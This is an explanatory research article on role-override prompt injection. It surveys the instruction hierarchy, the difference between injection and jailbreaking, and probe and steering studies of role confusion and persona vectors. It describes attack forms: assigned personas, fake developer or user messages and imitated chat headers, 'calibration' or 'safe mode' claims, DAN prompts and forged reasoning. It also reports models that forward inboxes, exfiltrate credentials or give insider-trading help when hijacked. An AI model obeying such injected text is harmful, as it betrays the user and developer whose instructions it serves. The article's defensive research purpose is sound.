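# Role-override prompt injection: how it works, how variants are generated, and how evaluations go wrong

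## What is a role-override prompt injection?

A role-override prompt injection is text that tells a language model it is now someone else, or that the text comes from someone with more authority than its real author, so that the model drops its instructions and does what the author wants. It is one kind of prompt injection, which is any text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the instructions it should follow. An attacker can type the text into a chat window, or leave it in a web page or email that a model will read later. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper that much of the later research builds on, describes a hypothetical email assistant. The user asks it to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it.

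### One stream of text

Although a chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, the model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that software converts the list of messages into that sequence before the model runs, usually inserting control tokens between messages. These tokens, called role tags, mark where a message starts and whose it is. Formats differ, even between chat models built on the same base model, and a model performs much worse with another model's tags. If the software leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's reply, some models will continue the user's message instead of answering it.

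Role tags began as a formatting trick. People once typed the words "User" and "Assistant" into prompts by hand, because a model given only a question might reply with another question (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Developers later replaced the typed words with tags that the software inserts and the user cannot control.

An agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, works from the same kind of sequence. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, shows a full session. The string starts with a system message containing general information such as the date, then a developer message with the application's instructions and a list of functions, then the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a line of reasoning and a function call, then stops. The application runs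 the function, adds the result as a tool message, and sends the entire string back, including the reasoning, with an open assistant message at the end. A web page that an agent fetches is added the same way, so text written by a stranger ends up in the same string as the developer's instructions.

An input's channel is its labelled source, which can be the system, developer, user, tool output, or the model's own reasoning and replies. (The harmony guide uses "channel" more narrowly, for subdivisions of the model's own output.) Input from all these sources reaches the model in the same form, separated only by tags, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this uniformity as the structural cause of prompt injection.

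### What authority each channel should carry

Developers intend each tag to indicate how the model should treat the text, as well as to name its role. According to Ye and colleagues, a user tag marks text as external, possibly hostile, and in need of a response. A reasoning tag marks the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. A tool tag marks outside material that the model should use but never obey.

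The instruction hierarchy turns this into a rule for conflicts: system instructions outrank the user's, and tool output informs but does not command. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024 with system messages at the top, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool outputs. OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current version as a procedure. Begin with $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go through the channels from the most trusted to the least. The instructions in channel $i$ pick out a set $C_i$ of acceptable responses. Then

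$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response lies in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't satisfy both, so it should disregard the user's request. If the developer has set up a car-sales bot and the user wants Spanish, the model can follow both instructions by selling cars in Spanish.

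Taken literally, this procedure would have the model follow any instruction in tool output, such as a web page, that doesn't conflict with other instructions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, is stricter. It assigns "No Authority" to tool messages and quoted text, so the model should ignore instructions there unless an applicable higher-level instruction has delegated authority to them. Wallace and colleagues similarly trained their model to ignore every instruction it met while browsing. The outcome of one version of the example below depends on this difference.

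### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

An application can receive text from its developer, its user, and third parties whose pages or files it reads. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the injected text. In an indirect prompt injection, the injected text is in third-party content, and the user is often the victim. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) also distinguishes the two by how the instructions reach the model.

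Wallace and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with work on direct injection and on prompts that make a model disclose its system message, and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with work on indirect injection. The term "prompt injection" comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote about the problem in 2022. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted input to a prompt that its developer trusts.

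Jailbreaking attacks a model's safety training to get something the model has learned to refuse in any application. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. The two attacks have different targets. An email assistant that forwards an inbox because of a prompt injection has followed an instruction from the wrong person, but it may not have broken any trained refusal, since forwarding email is part of its job.

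The categories overlap in practice. For example, "DAN" prompts told a chatbot that it had become a character free to do anything. Such a prompt is a jailbreak when a user types it into a bare chatbot to obtain forbidden content, but a direct injection when a user types it into an application to break a developer's rule, which is how Wallace and colleagues classify it. Some authors now describe both attacks in the same terms. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats jailbreaks and injections alike as hierarchy failures when they produce behaviour that conflicts with higher-priority instructions. The Model Spec supports this reading because it places OpenAI's fixed safety rules at a "root" level above the system message. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if the text impersonates a more privileged role.

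It is useful to call a role override a prompt injection if it overrides a developer's or user's instructions, and a jailbreak if it overrides only the model's trained refusals, even when the wording is identical.

### Two meanings of "role"

The word "role" has two senses in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In the technical sense, a role is a channel. The Model Spec defines it as the field that specifies the source of a message, which the application always sets from outside. In the everyday sense, a role is a part to play. The Model Spec also uses this sense, in an example where a developer tells the model it is playing the role of a maths tutor. The tutor is a persona, which is the character a model speaks and acts as. The default persona is a helpful assistant.

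Assigning a model a persona, meaning a way to speak and act, is ordinary and legitimate when the instruction comes through a channel with the authority to give it. A system message in Hugging Face's guide makes the model talk like a pirate, and the Model Spec lets a user ask for the same thing because no higher-authority instruction normally forbids it. The assignment becomes an override when the channel lacks that authority. A user who tells a car-sales bot that it is now a gardening helper is overriding the developer, and a web page that assigns any persona is overriding everyone with the authority to assign one.

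### Three forms, one example

A harmless example shows the forms a role override takes. A developer's system message tells a model to summarise, in three sentences, any page the user links to. The user links to a page about baking bread, and the application fetches it and passes its text to the model as tool output. Whoever wrote the page has added a passage meant to make the model print the number 4721.

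The number is harmless, and anyone can check for it. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of target in an online game. Players wrote prompts meant to make GPT-3.5 Turbo output "access granted" only in response to a secret code, and other players tried to get those two words without the code. A string comparison could show whether each attempt had succeeded, whereas a more realistic goal might have needed human judgement. The players produced more than 126,000 attacks.

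**A new persona.** The page's author writes that the reader is no longer a summariser but a machine whose only function is to display 4721. The passage need not claim that anyone in particular is speaking, because its author relies on the model adopting the role and doing what such a machine would do. Wallace and colleagues include a similar attack in their training data. The system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text announces an update, tells the model it is a greeting bot and demands one fixed greeting. The correct answer is still a list of verbs, including those in the injected passage. The persona need not be a person. Tensor Trust players repeatedly succeeded with an attack that told the model it was a sentient door with a new access code. Toyer and colleagues found that approach in 109 of 3,912 successful attacks and other role-play in 22, though they sorted the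 attacks with an automatic clustering method and call the frequencies very rough.

An injection can also **claim to come from a trusted channel**, without trying to change the model's persona. The passage presents itself as a notice from the developer or a new message from the user, and orders the summariser to reply with 4721. Its real tag stays the same, because the application set it and the page's author can't access it. Guo and colleagues test a version they call Impersonation, in which the attacker inserts a fake system message that gives the attacker authority. An attacker writing on the tool channel can impersonate an ordinary user instead, since users also outrank web pages. Ye and colleagues describe agent hijacking in terms of such fabricated user commands.

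Such claims range from a plain sentence about where the text came from to an imitation of the tags. *When Context Gets Root* cites ChatInject, an attack that wraps instructions in the target model's own chat format so that they look like a user's message. Well-built software should stop typed characters from acting as real control tokens, but Tensor Trust players found that the written form of one such token still disrupted some part of OpenAI's serving system. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where the software does block these tokens but the model still internally treats the passage as coming from the channel it imitates.

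**A new operating mode or protocol.** The author announces that the summariser has entered a calibration mode, that its usual instructions are suspended while the mode lasts, and that the only valid output is 4721. This changes the model's supposed circumstances. The model may keep its persona, and the announcement may have no named speaker. Wallace and colleagues illustrate jailbreaking with a user who declares that safe mode is off and then asks for help with a phishing email. The Model Spec contains a harder case, in which a genuine system message puts the model in a "safety testing mode" without safety policies. The model should still refuse a prohibited request, because even a system message, which has far more authority than a baking page, cannot lift a root-level rule.

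In all three versions the summariser should summarise the page about bread. It may also mention that the page contains an odd instruction, as the Model Spec has examples of models that flag suspicious text to the user. If the instruction is to output only 4721, every statement of the hierarchy gives this answer, because a response can't be both a three-sentence summary and a bare number. If the instruction is to add 4721 after the summary, the procedure in *IH-Challenge* could allow it as compatible. The Model Spec rules it out because tool output has no authority to make requests. Wallace and colleagues also rule it out, but because they hold that in a closed task such as summarising, no instruction inside the text is legitimate and the model should treat all of the text as material to summarise. An evaluator who uses a fixed number as the target therefore has to decide in advance whether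 a good summary with 4721 at the end counts as a success.

The demand for the bare number also replaces one task with another, whereas many textbook injections only break a constraint such as "never reveal the PIN". Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that the training sets OpenAI and NVIDIA built to teach the instruction hierarchy lacked conflicts between two goals. Persona overrides often look like such conflicts, although the paper's category is broader than role overrides.

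Real attacks mix the forms. The greeting-bot passage opens as an official update and then assigns a persona, and Toyer and colleagues describe players who took apart the attacks used against them and built the working pieces into their own. Those players recombined attacks by hand, and researchers now do so systematically. They start from a seed prompt, such as the plainest passage that casts the summariser as a number-printing machine. A variant is a rewriting of the seed prompt that keeps its goal, so a longer, more official-sounding passage that still tries to get 4721 printed is a variant, while one that targets the user's email is a different attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share judged successful, either of attempts (4721 appeared in 30 of 100 runs) or of goals (the attacker succeeded at least once for 6 of 10 different numbers), and a percentage means little unless the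 reader knows which was counted.

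## Why does a model obey text that only claims to come from a trusted source?

Suppose the passage on the bread page claims to be a message from the user. The page still carries its tool tag, so the model has received the information it needs to disregard the claim. Ye and colleagues argue that role confusion, the internal mistaking of text for the channel it imitates, arises because models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text reads, and only weakly from the tags. (Assigning a new persona works at least partly by other means.)

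Ye and colleagues have good evidence that false claims change a model's internal state, at least in the models they tested. It is less certain whether this change causes the model to obey, and results from later experiments differ between models.

### How a role probe works

At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from those numbers. Training a probe on real conversations may not reveal which channel a model assigns to a piece of text. In those conversations, the messages inside user tags also tend to look like questions or requests, so the probe might only learn to recognise questions.

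Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text with no speaker. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant reply and tool. Because the words were identical in all five copies, any consistent difference between the hidden states had to come from the tag. They kept only the hidden states of the words between the tags. Where a model's format would have put one role later in the sequence than the others, they padded the copies with filler so that the probe couldn't use position as a clue.

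The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, it gives each role $r$ a probability

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)},$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$, and the sum runs over all the roles. The token's "Userness" is the probability for the user role. Its "Toolness", "Systemness" and "CoTness" (from "chain of thought", meaning the model's reasoning) are the corresponding probabilities for the other channels. Most of the reported results come from a middle layer.

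A probe that works on web snippets might still fail on dialogue, so Ye and colleagues tested theirs on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the model's replies 5%. When they deleted every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%, even though the probe had been trained only on the effect of tags. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

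So writing style and tags push the hidden state in the same direction, and when they disagree, style pushes harder.

### User-style text inside tool tags

The tomato conversation is one example on one model. Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations. The user messages came from two public collections, and each model wrote its own replies. They compared the user messages inside their correct tags with the same messages inside tool tags, where text from a web page would appear.

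| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the middle column stayed between 76% and 88%, when it would have been close to zero if the tags determined it. The tags did have some effect, lowering Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. They must also leave a detectable trace on neutral text, because otherwise the probe could not have been trained, but that trace is small compared with the effect of style. The pattern held through the layers of all four models, so the tags did not override style later in processing.

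However, these were ordinary messages, with no attempt to hijack the models. The table shows that it is easy to make the models misidentify a channel internally, but not that doing so helps an attacker.

### Does the misreading predict obedience?

Ye and colleagues built an agent on gpt-oss-20b and gave it a command line and a workspace containing a file of simulated credentials. They asked it to summarise a web page in two or three sentences. The page was one of ten Wikipedia articles in which they had hidden a command, always worded the same way, to send the file to an outside server.

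The researchers wrote 212 templates that changed only the text around the command. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the command came from, 42 copied the message headers of 14 other models' chat formats, 67 used slightly altered headers (with different capitals or spacing, for example), and 30 made no claim about the source. The researchers then measured the Userness of the command alone, excluding the template's words.

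Ye and colleagues ranked 212 templates by the Userness of the command. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but the entire top 5%. Some made the claim in a sentence and others with an imitated header, but any web author could type either. The lowest-ranked templates presented the same command as tool output or as something the assistant had said.

The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts, drawing a template and an article at random each time, and grouped them by Userness. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The researchers measured Userness before the model had generated any response to the page.

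Templates that name the user could simply be better attacks, for reasons unrelated to the internal reading. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that includes both. If $p$ is the probability of success and $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, their fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}},$$

where $D_{\text{user}}$ equals 1 if the template names the user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for tools. Between two templates that declare the same role, ten extra percentage points of Userness multiply the odds of success by about 1.8. That is a substantial effect, and it counts against the idea that Userness merely records which role the template named.

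The coefficient of 0.84 means that, at equal Userness, the odds of success were still about 2.3 times as high for a template naming the user as for one naming the assistant. Either the probe imperfectly measures the model's representation of the channel, or the declaration also has an effect that the probe doesn't detect.

### Forged reasoning as a diagnostic

Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment on the channel a model has most reason to trust, its own reasoning. They placed passages that imitated a model's reasoning inside user messages containing harmful requests. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones, at 60% against 63% of attempts. A model that recognised the passages as outside text should have examined their arguments and rejected the bad ones.

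Another language model then reworded each forgery to remove the imitated style but keep the argument. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%, so most of the attack's success had depended on the style rather than the argument. On gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%, and the probe mostly classified the reworded passages correctly, as user text.

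These results date from late 2025. Ye and colleagues have since noted, in an informal write-up of the paper, that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think the models do this by learning to distrust text that doesn't sound like their own thinking, rather than by reading the tags correctly.

### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

That remark depends on a distinction that Ye and colleagues take from earlier work. A model can ignore the demand for 4721 on the bread page for two reasons. It may identify the passage as tool output, which has no authority to give instructions, or it may have been trained on many similar passages and learned to ignore them. Either kind of model ignores a familiar attack, but a newly worded attack should defeat only the second kind.

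*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes these two possibilities and a test to tell them apart. The researchers wrote system messages containing a rule about when to refuse, such as one forbidding a financial assistant to recommend particular investments, and paired them with user requests that broke the rule. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rule, either in the user's message, which has no authority over the system's rule, or in the system message, which does. A model that tracks channels should refuse in the first case and be more willing to comply in the second.

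GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, so it was somewhat sensitive to the source. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training, and it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The usual test puts attacks only in the user's message, and by that measure the fine-tuned model looks almost perfect. But it had become less sensitive to the source and reacted to the sentence wherever it appeared. The test was small, with 50 cases and ten responses to each, but the difference was large.

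In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the user's text could be read either as material for the system's task or as a new instruction, and the correct response always treated it as material. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. It got better at resisting real attacks from Tensor Trust and another online game, but it did so by learning two shortcuts instead of relying on the channel the text came through.

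One shortcut was to infer a message's role from the type of task it contained. The trained model would follow a user's request to check grammar, apparently because similar requests had appeared as system instructions in training. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training data, resistance to Tensor Trust's hijacking attacks rose from 33% to 72%.

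The retrained model had a different weakness. It treated the text nearest the beginning as the instruction. The researchers gave it a password-checking task with a user message designed to make it output a particular word, such as "apple". It resisted every time. When they inserted a few general sentences into the system message before the task, its success rate fell below 50%. To test whether the meaning of the extra sentences was responsible, they also kept the original words and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. As these numbers placed the system's task further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction.

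Wang and colleagues could patch this too with more data, but they expected further shortcuts to appear. They proposed training with an artificial gap in the position numbers between system and user text, so that every token's position helps indicate its channel. On the original training data, this raised resistance to Tensor Trust attacks that try to extract the system message from 33% to 62%, but raised resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%.

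The position shortcut also appears outside their fine-tuned models. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the beginning approached 100% Systemness, while the genuine system message scored about 5%.

### What happens when system and user disagree

If models track channels poorly, they should also mishandle conflicting instructions when there is no attacker. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of conflicting formatting rules that a program can check. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. The study combined 100 tasks with six pairs of rules and tested each pair both ways, swapping which rule was in the system message, for a total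 of 1,200 prompts.

The six models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, followed a single rule between 75% and 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When system and user rules conflicted, they followed the system's rule instead of the user's in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses on average, depending on the model. Adding a sentence saying the system's rule must always be followed helped several models, but the highest rate was 63.8%.

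All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The findings about what the models followed instead are still useful. The models had strong preferences among the rules themselves. For instance, every model preferred lower case to capitals and more than ten sentences to fewer than five, whichever channel the rule came through. Claims of status in ordinary prose also had a strong effect, according to a further result from Geng and colleagues that Zeng (2025) summarises in *Who is In Charge?*. Both rules were in the user's message, and the text attributed them to sources of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals. Models favoured the higher-status source much more reliably than they favoured the system message. A role override exploits this behaviour when it claims authority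 in words.

Outputs alone can't show why a model obeys the user over the system. It may have misread the channels, or it may have read them correctly and given the difference too little weight. Ye and colleagues tested whether their probes could predict this behaviour, using 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues' set. The ratio of Systemness to Userness in gpt-oss-20b, measured before it generated anything, predicted whether it would follow the user's instruction over the system's with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Prompt length had an AUC of 0.59. So misreading seems to account for part of these failures, but a good deal remains unexplained.

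### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

The agent experiment supports a limited causal claim. The researchers assigned templates at random and kept the command fixed, so the templates caused the differences in both success and Userness. This doesn't by itself show that a template raises success by raising Userness, because it might affect the probe's reading and the agent's obedience separately.

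A probe can't settle this, because a classifier can read a property from the hidden states even if the model never uses that property. *CounterSteer* (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that cleanly separated held-out attacks, then added or subtracted that direction without changing the text, a technique called steering. The attack success rate was about 30% with or without steering. The paper concluded that the direction reflected the model's decision but didn't help produce it.

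Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, raised this objection against role confusion after repeating the main experiments on a single consumer graphics card. He used gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful questions, and his results went in the same direction as the originals. (Another replication, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), rebuilt the probes on Qwen and Gemma models and obtained AUROCs, the same measure as AUC, of between 0.63 and 0.82. Its authors call that analysis exploratory, and it measured Systemness in user messages, not Userness in tool output.)

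Mogford then tested whether CoTness drives obedience by steering the model along the probe's reasoning direction, but the test was inconclusive. When he brought forged and reworded passages to the same CoTness, about 0.93, the forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded passages 25%. The two rates should have been close if CoTness drove obedience, so the result seemed to contradict Ye and colleagues. To check that his method could change behaviour at all, he also steered along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks. That barely changed the success rate either, so he withdrew the conclusion.

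He next tried patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Replacing the forged passage's hidden states with those of its reworded version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size lowered it just as much, so he couldn't attribute the drop to the role information. Two of his observations still suggest that role confusion isn't the cause. About 95% of the difference between the hidden states of forged and reworded passages lay outside the directions the probe uses, and CoTness no longer predicted success among passages written in the same style. Both observations are weak evidence because he tested only 16 questions on one model.

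One of the role-confusion paper's authors replied under Mogford's post. He agreed that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of how the model represents roles, not the cause, and said that the team's own steering had looked promising at first but wasn't robust. He based the causal claim on a different argument, from economics. When researchers there can't manipulate a cause directly, they look for something else that changes it and compare the outcomes. In his argument, the templates are what changes the cause. He argued that any rival explanation would need a factor that varies with the real tags when the words stay the same, that a false declaration can also trigger, and that affects obedience. Such a factor would be the model's sense of the role, or part of it. He conceded that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewording a passage changes many things at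 once.

The argument is reasonable but has a gap. Its method, which economists call instrumental variables, works only if the instrument affects the outcome solely through the supposed cause. A header that imitates the start of a user's message might make the command look like user text, but it might also make the command stand out from the article as the newest thing to respond to. That second effect may not show up on the probe, so it needn't vary with the real tags. It would explain the regression's leftover effect for templates that name the user, but so would an imprecise probe.

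Interventions that change behaviour provide better evidence. *CounterSteer* reports that steering gpt-oss-20b along the user-role direction alone changed how often injections succeeded. This supplies the missing causal step on the same model that Ye and colleagues used for their agent. On Qwen3-30B, steering of matched strength along the user-role direction did not change the success rate, but steering along a different direction, derived from the model's behaviour, did. The role reading at the injected text also failed to predict obedience in that model, and *CounterSteer* calls the reading "a model-specific correlate". Ye and colleagues found high Userness under tool tags in four models, including a Qwen3 model of that size. So a model can misread the channel, as measured by the probe, without that misreading controlling its behaviour.

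### The rival reading: the model registers the source and obeys anyway

The model may represent the text's true channel well enough but fail afterwards, when it decides what to do. Some findings fit this explanation better than role confusion. In Geng and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the conflict between instructions in about 20% of its responses, and in those it still followed the user's rule more often than the system's (38% against 31%). GPT-4o almost never followed the user's rule after mentioning a conflict, though it often satisfied neither rule.

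Zeng looked for the same thing inside Llama-3.1-8B by calculating how much each of two conflicting instructions pushed the model towards its first output token. The two pushed in opposite directions in about 26% of prompts when the conflict was between system and user, and in 16% when it was between a majority and a minority opinion. Yet the model usually followed the majority's instruction, while the system's usually lost to the user's. Zeng concludes that the model detects system–user conflicts more strongly but fails to resolve them in the system's favour. This is suggestive, but the rival reading requires the model to register which instruction came from the system, and it could detect a conflict without doing that. The measurement also covers only the first token of the response.

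*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) separates the two stages more directly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could read the role from the hidden states before the point at which patching along the role direction caused large changes in the agent's choice of tool. A failure could therefore occur after the model has represented the role but before that information has much effect on the action. The paired prompts also differed in which tool the task required, so the paper presents this as a test of the model's sensitivity to the direction, not as a comparison of roles alone.

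Two experiments would best distinguish the explanations. The first is to train a probe on text in which style and tag vary independently, so that half the user-style passages carry tool tags, and the other styles and tags are mixed in the same way. The existing probes, trained on neutral text, show that user-style text moves the hidden state towards "user", but they can't rule out that the model records the true tag somewhere else. If the new probe couldn't recover the tag from the injected words, the model would have lost that information, at least in any form a linear probe can read, and role confusion would be the natural explanation. If it could, the rival explanation would remain possible, and the next question would be whether the model uses the tag it has recorded.

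The second test is to take a successful injection and change the model's internal representation of its channel from user to tool, leaving the text the same. If role confusion explains the obedience, obedience should fall. It should hardly change on the rival reading, in which the model had the source right all along. Mogford's difficulties show that this test needs two controls. A random change of the same size should have no effect, and a change along a direction already known to affect obedience should change it. The opposite results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B suggest that the answer may differ between models. Asking the model who wrote the passage would be easier, but a correct answer wouldn't show that it had used the same information when it obeyed.

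Both experiments require access to hidden states, so outside researchers can run them only on open-weight models. Ye and colleagues probed four, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and ran the 1,000-attempt agent experiment on only the smallest. They note that gpt-oss-20b separates all its roles unusually cleanly, while in many models the reasoning role is harder to distinguish with a linear probe, so their main test case may be a favourable one. The public evidence for the largest closed models is behavioural. Forged reasoning worked on several of them in late 2025, which is consistent with role confusion, but only the companies that hold the weights could check whether that is the cause.

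## Why does assigning a new persona change what a model will do?

One version of the bread-page passage describes the summariser as a machine that displays numbers. It relies on the model taking up this new character, which a model can do because its default persona, the helpful assistant, is also a character it learned to produce.

### The assistant as one character among many

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large collection of human writing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how such a model can hold a conversation. Software places a preamble, written like the opening of a play, before the user's text to introduce a helpful assistant and give some sample dialogue. The model then writes the assistant's lines because they are the most likely continuation. But the preamble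 is short, and every later message adds to the text that the model continues, so a user can extend or replace the character, on purpose or by accident. The novels, screenplays and interviews in the training data provide many other characters for the model to play.

Many characters are consistent with a conversation so far, and each new message makes some of them more probable and others less. The model doesn't choose one in advance, as an actor would. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to playing Twenty Questions without ever thinking of an object. When asked at the end what the object was, the model names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

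On this account, a persona passage can work without being an instruction, as long as it makes another character more probable. Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) report in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* that they could bring out a persona either by telling a chatbot to play it or by addressing the chatbot as if it already were that person.

Shanahan and colleagues described base models and set aside the later training that turns a base model into a commercial chatbot. That training directly rewards the assistant's behaviour, so the effect of a persona prompt depends on how firmly the training fixes the default persona.

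### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an early explanation of why training a model to refuse doesn't hold. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These objectives can conflict, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the other two. The "DAN" prompts did this by giving detailed instructions for playing a character and requiring each reply to open with the character's name. Following these instructions seems harmless, but once the reply has opened in character, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

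Wei and colleagues call their other explanation mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the original training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Their clearest example is a request written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. An unfamiliar persona might exploit the same gap. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both categories, and tests mismatched generalisation with combinations of attacks.

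Wei and colleagues tested their ideas on 32 harmful requests by changing the content of an attack while keeping its form. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt required it to begin with an eager opening phrase, but with only 6% when it had to begin with "Hello!". It complied with 25% when the prompt listed rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals, and with none when those rules were reversed.

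The best role-play prompt in the study succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, all of which are now old models. Claude refused even a harmless request under the role-play prompts, so it had probably learned to reject that style of prompt. Other styles still worked on it.

Printing 4721 breaks no safety rule. Following the instruction conflicts instead with the summariser's training on whose instructions to follow, so results about harmful requests may not carry over to this case.

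### Finding the default persona in the hidden states

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for personas inside a model. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors that year, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. It starts with a plain description of a character trait, such as sycophancy. The researchers prompt the model to show the trait in one set of responses and to avoid it in another, average the hidden states in each set, and subtract:

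$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Steering along this vector strengthens the trait, and steering against it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's hidden states lie along the vector.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts assigning the character with 240 questions that could bring it out, producing 1,200 responses. A second language model judged whether each response was fully, partly or not at all in character. The researchers discarded responses that showed no role-play and averaged the hidden states of the rest, separately for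 full and partial role-play, so one role could yield two vectors. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model behaving normally.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the normal average and the average over roles:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \bar{h}_r,$$

where $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector from the fully in-character responses for role $r$, and the sum covers the $N$ roles that have such a vector. A response that lies far along $a$ is assistant-like, and a response at the other end resembles the average of the other characters.

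Such a subtraction always yields some direction, whether or not it reflects anything important in the model. Lu and colleagues had independent evidence that this one does. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone. In all three models, consultants and reviewers fell towards one end of the first component, and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts fell towards the other. When the researchers then added the default assistant, it fell within 3% of one extreme. So the characters differed most in how much they resembled the assistant, even though the analysis had not included it.

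The axis also seems to exist before chat training. When the researchers pushed two base models along it, the models' self-descriptions mentioned helpful human occupations, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious ones less often. This agrees with Shanahan and colleagues' view that developers build the assistant from characters already present in human writing.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) supports the general picture with a different technique. It identified individual internal features that shift a model between the assistant and role-play, and found signs that the model partly reuses whatever separates assistant replies from stories. The paper also built an assistant direction in a similar way, but used it only for measurement and did not claim it was the only direction for the assistant persona.

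### What persona prompts do to the model's position

Lu and colleagues followed one attack on Qwen turn by turn. The user's first message gave the model the persona of an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model's responses moved far from the assistant end of the axis, and it gave unethical information. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, but several ordinary how-to questions brought them back to their normal range. The model then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

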